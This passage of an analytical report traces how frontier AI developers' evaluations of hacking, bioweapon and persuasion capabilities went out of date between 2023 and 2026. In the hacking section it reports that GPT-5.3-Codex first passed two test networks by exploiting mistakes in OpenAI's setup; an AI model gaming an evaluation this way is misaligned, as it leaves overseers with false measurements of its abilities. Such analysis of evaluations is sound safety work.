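The likely explanation is compaction, a feature that condenses the model's earlier work so it can continue after filling its context window, the amount of text it can handle at once. OpenAI allowed the model up to ten context windows and attributed the model's better hacking scores largely to its ability to keep working on long tasks. Irregular had software for using compaction but not enough time to experiment with it.

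If OpenAI had used Irregular's results as its light check, it would have concluded that hacking ability had stalled and might have kept relying on GPT-5's assessment. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, the internal panel that reviews such ratings, agreed that the model was below High but recommended harder tests, faster work on safeguards, and making sure that outside testers were drawing out the models' full ability.

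The November rating looks right in hindsight, because GPT-5.1-Codex-Max failed all four of the harder networks that OpenAI added to its tests in February 2026. But the system card also predicted that models would reach High "in the near future", and OpenAI treated one as High eleven weeks later.

### GPT-5.3-Codex, which OpenAI could not rule out

OpenAI's *GPT-5.2-Codex System Card* again reports significantly stronger hacking skills and again rates the model below High. For the next coding model, the *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) acknowledges that OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model met the definition of High. But it was the first model to pass the warning levels OpenAI had set on all three tests, so the company could not rule High out and applied the stronger safeguards as a precaution.

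OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was less cautious in public. Fortune (2026) quotes him calling it "our first model that hits 'high' for cybersecurity".

| Model | CVE-Bench | Simulated networks passed, out of 15 | OpenAI's decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | About 80% | 9 | Below High |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 87% | 8 | Below High |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 90% | 12 | Treated as High |

On the capture-the-flag puzzles, GPT-5.3-Codex matched GPT-5.2-Codex. Its three-point gain on CVE-Bench amounts to about one of the 34 tasks that OpenAI ran. Nearly all of the visible improvement was on the simulated networks. GPT-5.2-Codex had passed one fewer of these than its predecessor, so a developer extrapolating from those results would have expected no gain from the next model.

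OpenAI might also have missed much of the improvement if it had kept the old test. On the 11 older networks, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max passed nine and GPT-5.3-Codex passed ten. On the four new ones, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max passed none and GPT-5.3-Codex passed two. Earlier models had succeeded on one of those two only when OpenAI gave them key information, which GPT-5.3-Codex didn't need. Like the hints in van Adrichem and colleagues' maths experiments, this help showed that models recorded simply as failing were already close to passing.

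The new model first got through two of the test networks by exploiting mistakes in OpenAI's setup. After OpenAI fixed the mistakes, the model solved one network in the intended way and failed the other.

Irregular again saw little change, describing GPT-5.3-Codex in its *Model Evaluation* as "materially similar" to the two GPT-5.2 models it had tested. The new model averaged 86% on network attacks, compared with 68% for GPT-5.2-Codex and 100% for GPT-5.2. It scored slightly below both at finding and exploiting flaws. It completed none of the scenarios in CyScenarioBench, because it lost direction over multiple stages and did not adapt when an early assumption proved wrong.

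This time Irregular used compaction, but it ran the new model in OpenAI's Codex software and the older ones in its own scaffold. Some of the differences in results could therefore come from the software.

If the models were similar, OpenAI was either too lenient with GPT-5.2-Codex or too strict with GPT-5.3-Codex. Too strict seems more likely, since a model that completes none of Irregular's scenarios is probably not ready to automate whole attacks on defended targets. But OpenAI was strict on purpose, because once a model passes every test that could have ruled out danger, the company has no good evidence for a lower rating, and underrating a dangerous model is much worse than overrating a safe one.

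Gemini 3 Pro also scored zero on CyScenarioBench, and Google kept it below the company's threshold. An official rating therefore depends partly on how a company handles uncertainty, so one company's ratings are hard to use as evidence about another's models.

### The jump to Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic's hacking tests stopped being useful shortly before its models improved dramatically. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, scored about 100% on Cybench, a public set of capture-the-flag puzzles. As *When the Evaluator Becomes the Evaluated* points out, Anthropic acknowledged in the model's system card that it could no longer use current benchmarks to track progress in hacking.

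In March, Anthropic wrote that Opus 4.6 was far better at finding and fixing software flaws than at exploiting them. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) show in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* that this description soon went out of date for Anthropic's best model. Opus 4.6 had tried several hundred times to turn flaws it had found in Firefox into working attacks, and succeeded twice. Mythos Preview succeeded 181 times when Anthropic repeated the experiment.

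The test left out some of Firefox's protections, so these attacks would not have worked on an ordinary user's browser. Nearly all of the successes relied on the same two flaws, but Mythos Preview still did better than the older models when Anthropic removed those flaws from the test. The company's researchers also used the model to find previously unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser.

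The March description was accurate for Opus 4.6, but Anthropic had been using an early version of Mythos Preview internally since 24 February. Through no fault of their own, outsiders who relied on the published description to judge the best existing model were using an estimate that was already out of date.

CyberGym, a standard benchmark in which models reproduce known flaws in real software, showed a much smaller change, which on its own would have looked like ordinary progress. Anthropic reported 83% for Mythos Preview and 67% for Opus 4.6. Epoch AI later used 74% for Opus 4.6, based on a note in a later system card. That figure would cut the gap to 9 points. Epoch AI also suspects that scores are close to the highest achievable, because some tasks are too vaguely worded for a model to solve reliably.

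Carlini and colleagues write that Anthropic did not explicitly train Mythos Preview in these hacking skills, which they say emerged from general improvements in coding, reasoning and autonomy. *Thoughts On Claude Mythos* (2026), a blog post, explains the skills differently, saying that Mythos Preview was probably the first model whose developer had seriously used reinforcement learning to teach it hacking.

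The post presents this only as a suspicion, and Anthropic knows how it trained its own model, so Anthropic's account deserves more weight. The two explanations can also overlap, because ordinary programming training can include finding and fixing security flaws.

If hacking skill follows from coding skill, a developer should retest hacking after any large improvement in coding, even if the developer did nothing specific to improve hacking. If hacking skill comes from targeted training, a developer that does no such training could rely on its old results for longer. Outsiders would then find it harder to judge whether the old results still apply, because they can see general progress in public benchmarks but usually cannot see what a company trains its models on.

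### A domain without a threshold

Anthropic had no official threshold for hacking ability, so Mythos Preview could not cross one. The company's Responsible Scaling Policy sets thresholds for known chemical and biological weapons, new weapons of those kinds, misaligned AI in high-stakes settings, and automated research. However, an Anthropic team did assess hacking ability as part of the company's routine tests of Opus 4.6.

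The test results for Mythos Preview worried Anthropic enough that it gave the model only to selected partners, to use in securing their own software. It said this decision did not stem from the requirements of its policy.

Anthropic therefore had no formal low rating that could turn out wrong. But without a threshold, nobody can calculate how far below it a model is, so nobody can say how long to rely on an old result or which gain should trigger a new assessment. The company acted on its own judgment after seeing what the model could do.

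The July 2026 version of Anthropic's policy still had no hacking threshold. rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that the next risk report had no chapter on hacking and no rating for it, even though hacking was the biggest reason for the changes in the report. Mowshowitz finds the omission odd. He understands the argument that hacking alone is not catastrophic enough, but thinks the company has to deal with it in practice.

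Anthropic had no threshold for hacking ability, but it restricted Mythos Preview more tightly than OpenAI restricted GPT-5.3-Codex under its own threshold. OpenAI gave logged-in users access to that model's hacking skills by default and relied on monitoring to catch abuse. However, Mythos Preview was also much better at hacking, and Anthropic's policy does not commit it to restricting its next model as tightly.

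### AISI's trend and how models overtook it

Among public forecasts of hacking ability, AISI's are the most similar to METR's time horizons. AISI calculates them in much the same way, but for small, self-contained hacking tasks. It has measured how long humans take on over a third of these tasks. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a horizon of 16 minutes at an 80% success rate with 2.5 million tokens.

According to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, the institute estimated in November 2025 that models' cyber time horizons were doubling every eight months. In February 2026, it cut the estimate to 4.7 months, measured from the arrival of reasoning models in late 2024. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then substantially exceeded even the faster trend.

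The first revision alone considerably shortened the time a developer could rely on an old result. If a model was two doublings below a danger level, newer models would reach that level in 16 months under the November estimate, but in a little over nine under the February estimate.

Later models improved faster than either estimate. Going from Sonnet 4.5's 16-minute horizon to eight hours requires 4.9 doublings, which would take more than three years at the November pace and almost two at the February pace. About seven months after Sonnet 4.5, Mythos Preview completed all six of AISI's tasks of eight hours or longer on every attempt. Six tasks are too few to prove an eight-hour horizon, and Sonnet 4.5 may not have been the best hacker of its time, so this comparison exaggerates the pace somewhat, but both estimates would still be too slow even after a large correction.

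Two checks supported AISI's February estimate. Leaving out any single model kept the doubling time between 4.1 and 5.0 months, and METR's data on software tasks gave a similar figure of 4.2 months. These checks could show only that the trend fitted past results well, not that it would continue. AISI does not know whether the two new models are an isolated jump or the start of a faster trend, and its longest task, at 12 hours, is too short to measure them properly.

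Epoch AI combined about fifteen hacking benchmarks into one index and reached a similar conclusion. It put Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months, and GPT-5.5 about three months ahead, with an interval of 1 to 5 months. A fluke in testing one model is a less likely explanation when two companies' models move ahead of the trend within a short time. However, Anthropic found that Mythos 5, released in June, was only modestly better at hacking than Mythos Preview.

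Most of the benchmarks in Epoch's index measure how well a model can exploit a flaw. The evidence of a jump in the ability to find flaws is weaker. Epoch tracked the number of serious flaws on public record among 21 organisations. In April the number was 142% above its 2025 average, and in May it was 262% above. But Anthropic had offered its partners up to $100 million in computing credits, so they may have been looking harder. In curl, heavily audited software that other AI tools had already scanned, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw, and the lead maintainer saw no evidence that it was better than those tools.

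Two skills within the same risk domain seem to have improved at different rates. Before Mythos Preview, models were already good at finding flaws but poor at exploiting them, and an attacker needs both skills. A developer that had averaged the two would have expected a modest gain and missed that the main obstacle, poor exploitation, had been removed.

### The simulated attacks and the version that AISI tested

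AISI runs two simulated attacks, which it calls cyber ranges. The Last Ones targets a corporate network, and Cooling Tower includes the kind of system that controls industrial equipment. The table shows how many of ten attempts each model completed from start to finish.

| Model | The Last Ones | Cooling Tower |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, early version | 3 | 0 |
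| GPT-5.5 | 3 | 0 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 | 3 |

Complete successes rose more abruptly than partial progress. Opus 4.6 averaged 16 of the 32 steps in The Last Ones but never completed all of them, and the early version of Mythos Preview averaged 22.

AISI's first published results were for the early version of Mythos Preview, which failed Cooling Tower. According to Epoch AI, Anthropic's partners had received the newer version on 7 April, so AISI's first scores understated the hacking ability of a model that companies were already using. Some commentators concluded that GPT-5.5 was about as good at hacking as Mythos Preview, which was roughly true of the early version.

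Both results had the same model name, so this was not a case of reusing an older model's result in the usual sense. AISI concludes that large jumps in ability do not always require a new model release. A developer that starts a new assessment only when a new model arrives could miss a change of this size.

AISI also warns against drawing strong conclusions from these successes, because the simulated networks are small and vulnerable, have no active defenders, and don't penalise a model for setting off alarms. The model also starts with access to the network. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack weakly defended company networks by itself, but it could not say whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones. AISI is now building simulated networks with defences, partly because the undefended ones will soon be too easy to distinguish the best models.

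### Whether the warnings worked

There is a good case that advance warnings worked in this domain. OpenAI predicted in November 2025 that a model would soon reach High, and its advisory group asked for faster work on safeguards. When GPT-5.3-Codex came out, OpenAI had safeguards ready and described them as the result of months of work, so it had started before any model needed them. Google's alert came more than a year before any model reached its threshold. Anthropic saw early signs of strong general ability while it was still training Mythos Preview, and withheld the model from general release after tests showed how well it could hack.

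On this view, the low ratings were not a serious failure, because each company said that its models were improving, expected the rating to change, and acted when it did. The same sequence has since begun one level higher. Later in 2026, OpenAI could not rule out Critical hacking ability in Astra.

The warnings predicted the direction of change much better than its size. "In the near future" turned out to mean eleven weeks, but it could have described a year almost as well. AISI's trend was the most precise public warning, and models exceeded it twice in about six months. Anthropic's warning was based on the new model itself, when the company had only weeks to decide what to do with it.

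All of these warnings came from testing each new model for hacking and making the tests harder as scores rose. If OpenAI had dropped hacking from its later assessments because o1 was rated Low, it would not have had the November result to base a prediction on or the February result that showed the prediction was right.

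## Biological weapons: errors in both directions

Researchers can't test a model's help with biological weapons directly, the way they can test a hacking attack on a practice network, so they use substitutes such as exam questions, written plans and harmless laboratory work. Experts underestimated how soon models would do well on the exam questions, then overestimated how much the same generation of models would help beginners in a laboratory.

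### Two reassuring early studies

*The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024) describes an exercise that the research organisation RAND ran with two language models available in summer 2023. Twelve teams of three people played groups planning an attack, with three teams in each of four scenarios. In each scenario, one team had only the internet and the other two also had a model. Three extra teams with different mixes of experience used models too. The teams had seven weeks, and each member could spend up to 80 hours on the plan.

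Eight specialists graded every plan from 1 to 9, once for its biology and once for its practical organisation. The overall score was the geometric mean of the two grades, which is the square root of their product. A plan with a 9 for biology and a 1 for organisation would score 3, while an ordinary average would give it 5. The geometric mean makes sense here because an attack fails if either half is unworkable.

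Teams with a model did not produce significantly better plans. But only four teams worked without one, so the exercise could easily have missed a moderate effect. Mouton and colleagues also thought that differences between the people in each team probably mattered much more than access to a model. They concluded that planning an attack was beyond the models of the time, but said they had not measured how far beyond. A developer needs to know that distance when deciding whether to skip a domain, and a null result does not provide it.

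OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (January 2024) reported a larger trial, in which 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students answered questions about the stages of making a biological threat. Everyone had internet access, and half of each group also had GPT-4, with the biologists using a version that did not refuse requests. On a 10-point scale, GPT-4 raised average accuracy by 0.88 points for the biologists and 0.25 for the students. Neither gain was statistically significant, but with about 25 people in each arm, the trial could have detected only very large effects. GPT-4 also lacked web browsing and data analysis tools, which OpenAI thought might have made it considerably more useful.

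OpenAI said the result showed at most a mild uplift and presented the trial as a possible tripwire for later models. It also cited RAND's finding to suggest that the public version of GPT-4, which had more safeguards, might help even less.

By September 2025, Anthropic considered RAND's result out of date. Its *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) describes planning trials similar in design to RAND's. Participants who used Claude 4 models, especially Claude Opus 4, scored much higher than those with only the internet, and their plans had far fewer critical errors. Anthropic quoted RAND's advice to keep monitoring newer models.

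Differences in study design probably explain part of the change. RAND advised its teams on getting around refusals, whereas Anthropic removed Claude's safeguards. RAND's teams also had seven weeks to find things out for themselves, while Anthropic's participants had two days. But those participants did better with Opus 4 than with the weaker Claude Sonnet 4, so the model also made a difference.

Anthropic's trial was small, with 8 to 10 people in each group, according to Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025). That list, from July 2025, shows no human uplift trial for any of the six other developers it covers, including Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI. OpenAI had run a trial with GPT-4, but it was 18 months old by then. Most leading developers therefore had no recent trial of their own to measure how much their models helped people, and had to rely on other tests.

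### The virology test and the forecast for 2030

The most widely used of those tests is the Virology Capabilities Test, which asks about problems that come up in virology labs. Expert virologists with internet access averaged 22.1% on questions from their own specialties. In April 2025, the paper introducing the test reported that OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8% and outscored 94% of the experts on questions from each expert's own specialty.

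In July 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute published a survey of 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters with strong records. It asked when a model would match the best of five teams of virologists on the test. According to the abstract of the study, *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, the median respondent expected this to happen after 2030. The researchers then had teams of virologists take the test and found that o3 already matched the top team.

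The forecast was therefore too late by at least five years, and it was out of date within months of the survey. Results on other tests had given some warning. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* shows that models mostly scored below experts on public multiple-choice biology tests in early 2023, then quickly passed the experts and approached perfect scores. Someone extrapolating from those results would probably have chosen an earlier date than the specialists did.

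In the survey for Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, the median expert put the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths at 0.3%. The estimate rose to 1.5% if a model matched the top team. In a separate scenario where AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus, the estimate rose to 1.25%, but it fell back to 0.4% with both safeguards on models and compulsory screening of DNA orders.

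Taken literally, o3's score should have multiplied the experts' estimate by five. Yet a different panel that the institute surveyed later in 2025, after the o3 result, still gave a median estimate of 0.3% for a slightly broader kind of outbreak. The second panel may have expected safeguards to work, or it may have doubted that answering virology questions makes much difference to what an attacker can do, a question on which better evidence soon appeared.

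### Claude Opus 4 and a threshold Anthropic could not rule out

In 2025, Anthropic required stronger safeguards for any model that could significantly help people with basic technical training, such as a science degree, make or obtain biological weapons. In its system card for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February, Anthropic judged the model "sufficiently far away" from that threshold, but the individual test results were less reassuring.

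In one trial, participants spent up to 12 hours over two days writing a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Outside contractors scored an average of 24% without Claude and 50% with it, and Anthropic's own staff averaged 27% and 57%. Both groups scored about 2.1 times as high with Claude. Anthropic's analysis suggested that an uplift of up to 2.8 times in a realistic trial would keep the risk acceptable, and that five times or more would add significant risk. To be cautious, Anthropic applied similar limits to the written trial.

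This trial could not have reached the upper limit. People without a model scored 24%, so even a perfect score with one would have been an uplift of only 4.2 times. A score above 67% would have exceeded the lower limit of 2.8 times, and Anthropic had separately set an average score of 80% as a sign of danger. But a ratio is a poor warning signal when the comparison group already scores about a quarter of the marks.

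Several other tests could no longer rule out danger. The model scored 69.7% on a long virology task, where Anthropic would have dismissed the risk below 50% and assumed it above 80%. The model had already passed the human baseline on the Virology Capabilities Test. Anthropic also stopped using a set of laboratory-skill questions to rule out danger because scores had become too high. The low rating depended largely on the planning trial, in which every plan still had at least one critical error, and on outside specialists who found mistakes that would have stopped a real attempt.

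In the same system card, Anthropic saw a "substantial probability" that its next model would need the stronger safeguards. This was a better warning than most in hacking because it was specifically about the next model, and Anthropic acted on it. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that after releasing Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the company decided to protect its next most advanced model whether or not tests showed this was necessary. It wanted the safeguards ready early to have time to find their faults.

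Claude Opus 4 followed in May. Anthropic released it with stronger protection against theft of the model and with classifiers, which are separate models that monitor conversations and block a narrow range of dangerous information. Anthropic had not established that Opus 4 had crossed the threshold, and said it might relax the safeguards if further tests showed that the model was below it. In TIME's *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic*, Jared Kaplan, the company's chief scientist, said the model was close enough that the company could not rule out the risk.

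Only some of the tests gave evidence of a jump. Opus 4 did substantially better than Claude 3.7 Sonnet on the long virology tasks, and some outside specialists told Anthropic that its behavior was qualitatively different from that of any model they had tested. The Stack quotes Anthropic's summary that these specialists saw much higher risk in parts of the process but still found errors that would have stopped many attackers.

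Other tests showed no clear progress. Anthropic reported that Opus 4 gave better answers than experts on 17 of 33 questions about biological weapons, compared with 18 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. On a set of creative biology questions, Opus 4 scored 0.45 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 0.41, a difference well within the margin of error. If Anthropic had used these two tests as its light check, it would have found no reason to look further. But Anthropic considered the scoring of the 33 questions unreliable because people graded the answers by hand, so the similar results were weak evidence that the model had not improved.

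OpenAI did much the same a few weeks later. In June, its head of safety systems, Johannes Heidecke, said he expected some successors of o3 to reach the company's High level for biology (Fortune, 2025). When OpenAI released an agent that could browse the web and use a computer, it treated the agent as High, though it acknowledged in *ChatGPT agent* that it had no definitive evidence that the agent could help a novice cause severe biological harm. The company had explained in *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* that it would not wait for an attack before deciding how much protection was enough.

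### The laboratory trial

While both companies were taking these precautions, a non-profit called Active Site was testing whether models helped people do the physical work. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports on 153 people with almost no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. For eight weeks in summer 2025, they worked alone in a fully equipped laboratory on harmless tasks that stand in for the practical side of making a virus. The researchers randomly assigned them to have either only the internet or the internet and access to the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, including Opus 4. These versions had no safety classifiers.

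Participants received a goal for each task but no instructions, and had to choose the materials they needed from a list that included irrelevant ones. The staff who judged the results did not know which group each sample came from.

The main measure was how many people finished three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. Four of the 77 people with AI models finished all three (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without (6.6%). Before the results came in, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 30 generalist "superforecasters", 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists to predict them. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, reports the median forecasts shown in the table.

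| | Internet only | Internet and models |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% |
| All 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The virologists made the worst predictions, even though they presumably knew the work best. They may have forgotten how hard the work is for a beginner. But there were only 17 of them, so the difference between the groups could be partly chance.

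The forecasters made two mistakes, and the first is easier to establish. They expected too many people to finish, even without models. They also expected models to multiply the success rate by 2.25, from 12% to 27%. The trial's confidence interval for that multiple runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so 2.25 is still just possible. Very few people finished in either group, so the trial had little power to detect a difference. If models had raised the completion rate from 6.6% to about 12%, a trial of this size would have had only a 36% chance of detecting the effect.

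Hong and colleagues found signs of a smaller benefit. On the cell-growing task, 69% of participants with models succeeded, compared with 55% of those without. This difference narrowly missed statistical significance, but it was significant among participants who attended nearly every session (80% compared with 62.5%). People with models also finished that task about six days sooner. The researchers divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, and the group with models had a higher completion rate on 21 of them.

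Hong and colleagues then pooled the evidence from all the tasks in a statistical model, which estimated that access to AI models multiplied success on a typical task by about 1.4 (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62). They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the main analysis, which they had specified in advance. Still, it suggests that finding no significant difference does not mean the AI models gave no help.

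For the three core tasks together, the same model estimated a multiple of 1.3, with an upper limit of 2.35. Even the upper limit is below the 2.8 that Anthropic had considered acceptable in a realistic trial, so Opus 4 may well have been below the threshold that Anthropic couldn't rule out in May. The evidence is weak because the participants were not expert at using AI models and the trial left out parts of a real attempt, such as obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory.

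This does not make Anthropic's decision wrong. The company had only written plans and exam scores to go on, the laboratory results were months away, and it had said openly that the safeguards might be unnecessary. If the decision was a mistake, its consequences were some blocked conversations and extra computing.

### Why test scores and laboratory success came apart

Experts write exam questions in their own vocabulary. A model that answers them well is most useful to someone who can ask an equally precise question and recognise a bad answer, and novices often can't do either. Hong and colleagues suggest this as one reason the trial results differed from the exam results, and why other studies have found models useful to trained researchers.

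The DNA task supports this explanation. Participants with models requested their first materials sooner than the others, but were no more likely to request the right ones, because the models often suggested incorrect DNA sequences and supplies. The models were better at giving step-by-step instructions for growing cells, the task where they seemed to help most.

Some laboratory skills, such as telling by sight whether cells are healthy, are also hard to put into words. Participants with and without models both rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. Over the eight weeks, those without models became more convinced that a model would have helped them, while those with models became less convinced that theirs did.

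Participants may also have failed to elicit the models' full capabilities, the same problem that makes scores on other tests too low. Each participant had four hours of general training in using models, and 40% of those with access to models never uploaded a photograph of their work. But participants who used models more did no better on the cell task, so encouraging more use might not have changed the results much.

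Exam scores and written plans leave out nearly all of the physical obstacles to making biological weapons. Epoch AI argued that, largely for this reason, developers' tests did not provide strong evidence that models could enable amateurs to make such weapons. It was unsure how much the obstacles mattered and thought that laboratory trials would probably be needed to find out.

An earlier laboratory trial had led Anthropic to suspect that hands-on skill might be less of an obstacle than many people thought. In 2024, it had eight people attempt some basic procedures, with or without Claude. It found no uplift, but everyone did surprisingly well. In the Active Site trial, more than half of the internet-only group also managed to grow cells, but few people completed the harder tasks. Anthropic's pilot had been too small and its tasks too easy to show how people would do on longer work.

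### What the trial says about models of late 2026

A developer could now misuse the Active Site result just as someone might once have misused RAND's. The trial ended in August 2025, more than 15 months ago. If the help AI gives with laboratory work had improved as fast as METR's time horizons for software, it would have doubled about four times since then. It may not have improved at that pace, because laboratory work is harder to check automatically than code, but there is no reason to assume that it hasn't changed at all.

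Some parts of the result should hold for longer than others. The internet-only group's low completion rate shows how hard the work is for beginners, which a new model does not change. Problems with hands-on skill will probably fade slowly too, unless people get much better visual guidance or machines do the work for them. But wrong DNA sequences could disappear with a single model release. Hong and colleagues warn against using their results to estimate the worst that the most advanced models could do, and note that newer biology-specific systems make far fewer sequence errors.

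A later experiment shows how much the user and setting matter. OpenAI's *Measuring AI's capability to accelerate biological research in the wet lab* (2025) reports that GPT-5 suggested changes that made a standard DNA procedure 79 times more efficient. GPT-5 became available to Active Site's participants during their trial, and assembling DNA was one of the tasks they found hardest. The two results are compatible, because improving a procedure that already works is a different problem from getting a beginner to complete one. OpenAI's figure is evidence that GPT-5 can give practical help in a laboratory, but it is little evidence of how much it helps novices.

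Models have continued to improve people's performance on written tasks. In a trial with Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic found that biologists with doctorates scored almost twice as high on a written virology exercise with the model as with only the internet. In a 2026 trial with Claude Mythos Preview, specialists with a model averaged 0.64, compared with 0.37 for those without, though no plan was fully workable. Participants in both trials could notice some of a model's mistakes, so the trials fill a gap that Active Site left. Neither trial tested whether anyone could carry out the plans.

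Exam questions have almost stopped being informative. In April 2026, SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation that helped create the virology test, examined an unreleased model and found that it beat every human expert score on its knowledge tests. The model's results were strong but less conclusive on multi-step tasks that required biological software.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) shows that by July the company was treating even the cheapest of its three new models as High. Once a company does that, the model's safety depends heavily on how well its safeguards work. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* found that the flagship model refused 66% of high-risk biology requests, while the best systems refused more than 90%.

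The system card for GPT-6.2, OpenAI's latest family of models, describes tests of quite different abilities (quoted in Turner, 2026, *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card*). In one, the model has to predict the outcomes of 21 unpublished experiments. In another, it has to invent new methods for computational biology. In a third, it does several weeks of simulated laboratory work on harmless organisms on its own, operating instruments and recovering from mistakes.

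The simulation matters for the Active Site result because no novice does the lab work in it. If a model could direct an automated laboratory, an attacker's poor manual skills would be less of an obstacle. But the simulation assumes an advanced, well-equipped facility, which few attackers have, and success in it may not carry over to real equipment. OpenAI has not yet decided what score would be worrying.

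OpenAI also asked two leading specialists in pandemic science to test whether GPT-6.2 Astra would come up with new biological threats. They used short, open-ended requests, as an attacker without specialist knowledge might. They reported that the model was weak at this and struggled to combine known ideas into anything new. This is good evidence that the model would not give a dangerous idea to someone who barely knew what to ask, but much weaker evidence about what a specialist could get from it with weeks of detailed questioning.

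None of the tests Turner quotes measures what Active Site measured. Repeating that trial with current models would provide the most useful new evidence, and the forecasters have already predicted the result. After learning how wrong they had been, they expected 7% of people with models to finish the core tasks in 2026 and 11% in 2030. The quartiles of the 2026 forecasts were 6% and 7.5%, a very narrow range for a group whose previous median was about five times too high. They may be right, but they seem to have replaced an overestimate with a figure very close to the last result.

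### Which belief went out of date

The belief that models knew less than specialists was reasonable in early 2023, doubtful by late 2024, when Claude 3.5 Sonnet had passed the human baseline in Anthropic's tests, and wrong by April 2025. A developer that had skipped biology tests because GPT-4 barely improved people's answers would have missed this change.

The finding that models do not help people write better plans also went out of date, although the newer trials used different methods and the plans still contained serious errors. The 2025 evidence on novices doing laboratory work by hand corrected the opposite error. Experts had assumed that knowledge would turn into laboratory success much more easily than it did.

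That correction can also become an outdated assumption. RAND tested models from summer 2023. About a year and a half later, by February 2025, Anthropic found that Claude roughly doubled scores in a planning trial. Active Site's result is now almost as old as RAND's was then.

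## Persuasion: a risk domain removed from one list and added to another

Developers could correct their early beliefs about hacking and biology because they kept testing new models in both domains. OpenAI gave up the chance to do the same for persuasion in April 2025, when it removed that domain from its Preparedness Framework. Five months later, Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation, which overlaps heavily with persuasion, to its own framework.

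### Medium ratings, then no rating

OpenAI began tracking persuasion in December 2023, in the first version of its framework, alongside hacking, model autonomy, and chemical, biological, nuclear and radiological weapons. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, points out that a model at the top risk level, Critical, could persuade almost anyone to act on a belief against their own interests.

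In 2024, OpenAI rated both GPT-4o and o1 Medium for persuasion, one level above their Low ratings for hacking. GPT-4o only just reached Medium. Its political messages were no more persuasive than human ones overall, though they did better in three of twelve comparisons. OpenAI ranked o1's arguments above roughly 80% to 90% of human replies on a Reddit debating forum. Under the rules of the time, OpenAI could not release a model rated High, the next level above Medium, until safeguards had brought the rating down.

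If OpenAI had been dropping domains because of low scores, it would have dropped hacking first. It kept hacking and dropped persuasion.

### The five criteria

In the April 2025 framework, OpenAI tracks a domain only if the risk meets five criteria. There must be a plausible route from the ability to severe harm. Tests must be able to measure abilities that correspond closely to that harm. The harm must be severe, which OpenAI defines as death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It must be "net new", meaning that nobody could have brought it about in the same way with the tools of 2021. It must also be either immediate or impossible to remedy.

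OpenAI wrote that persuasion did not fit these criteria but did not say which ones it failed. Severity is a likely one. If a foreign government used a model to swing an election, the harm would count as severe only if it led to deaths or losses on that scale. Many people would consider a stolen election severe in itself, so the exclusion depends partly on which harms OpenAI chose to count.

OpenAI's best argument is probably that persuasion causes harm more slowly. An influence campaign usually takes weeks or months, which gives journalists, platforms and opponents time to respond, whereas a released virus may spread before anyone notices it. However, a country cannot easily rerun an election if it discovers the campaign after the vote.

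The case for removing persuasion is weaker on novelty. OpenAI counts an outcome as new if AI makes it possible at a new scale or cost, or for a new kind of attacker. Propaganda is old, but a small group holding a million individual conversations at once might well count as new. OpenAI had also been testing persuasion for over a year, so it could measure something, although a change in someone's survey answer is very different from thousands of deaths.

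OpenAI also argued that many of the problems need society-wide solutions. It cited its work with C2PA, a coalition that sets standards for recording the origin of digital content, and its support for state laws on the subject in Florida and California. For its own products, OpenAI relies on limits on political campaigning and lobbying, investigations into misuse, and its Model Spec, the public description of how its models should behave. Shyam Krishna of RAND Europe told Fortune (2025) that OpenAI seemed to be reclassifying persuasion from a core risk to a matter for regulators or its ordinary usage rules.

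These measures can stop some abuse whether or not anyone tests the model. But none sets a level of persuasive ability at which OpenAI must strengthen its safeguards. If a new model were twice as persuasive as the last one, the usage rules would stay the same, and OpenAI might learn of the change only from how people used the model.

The framework still covers some persuasion under other names. OpenAI's description of long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out something like a hacking attack without human direction, includes tricking people when the attack requires it. Long-range autonomy is one of OpenAI's research categories, which are domains it studies but does not yet track. That research could therefore cover a model that persuades an employee to reveal a password, but it would not cover one that changes voters' minds.

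### Google's opposite decision

Google's first framework, from May 2024, covered autonomy, biosecurity, hacking and AI research. In September 2025, Google added harmful manipulation. A model reaches the threshold if it could "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in high-stakes settings over the course of its interactions with people, and if that change could reasonably be expected to add to harm on a severe scale.

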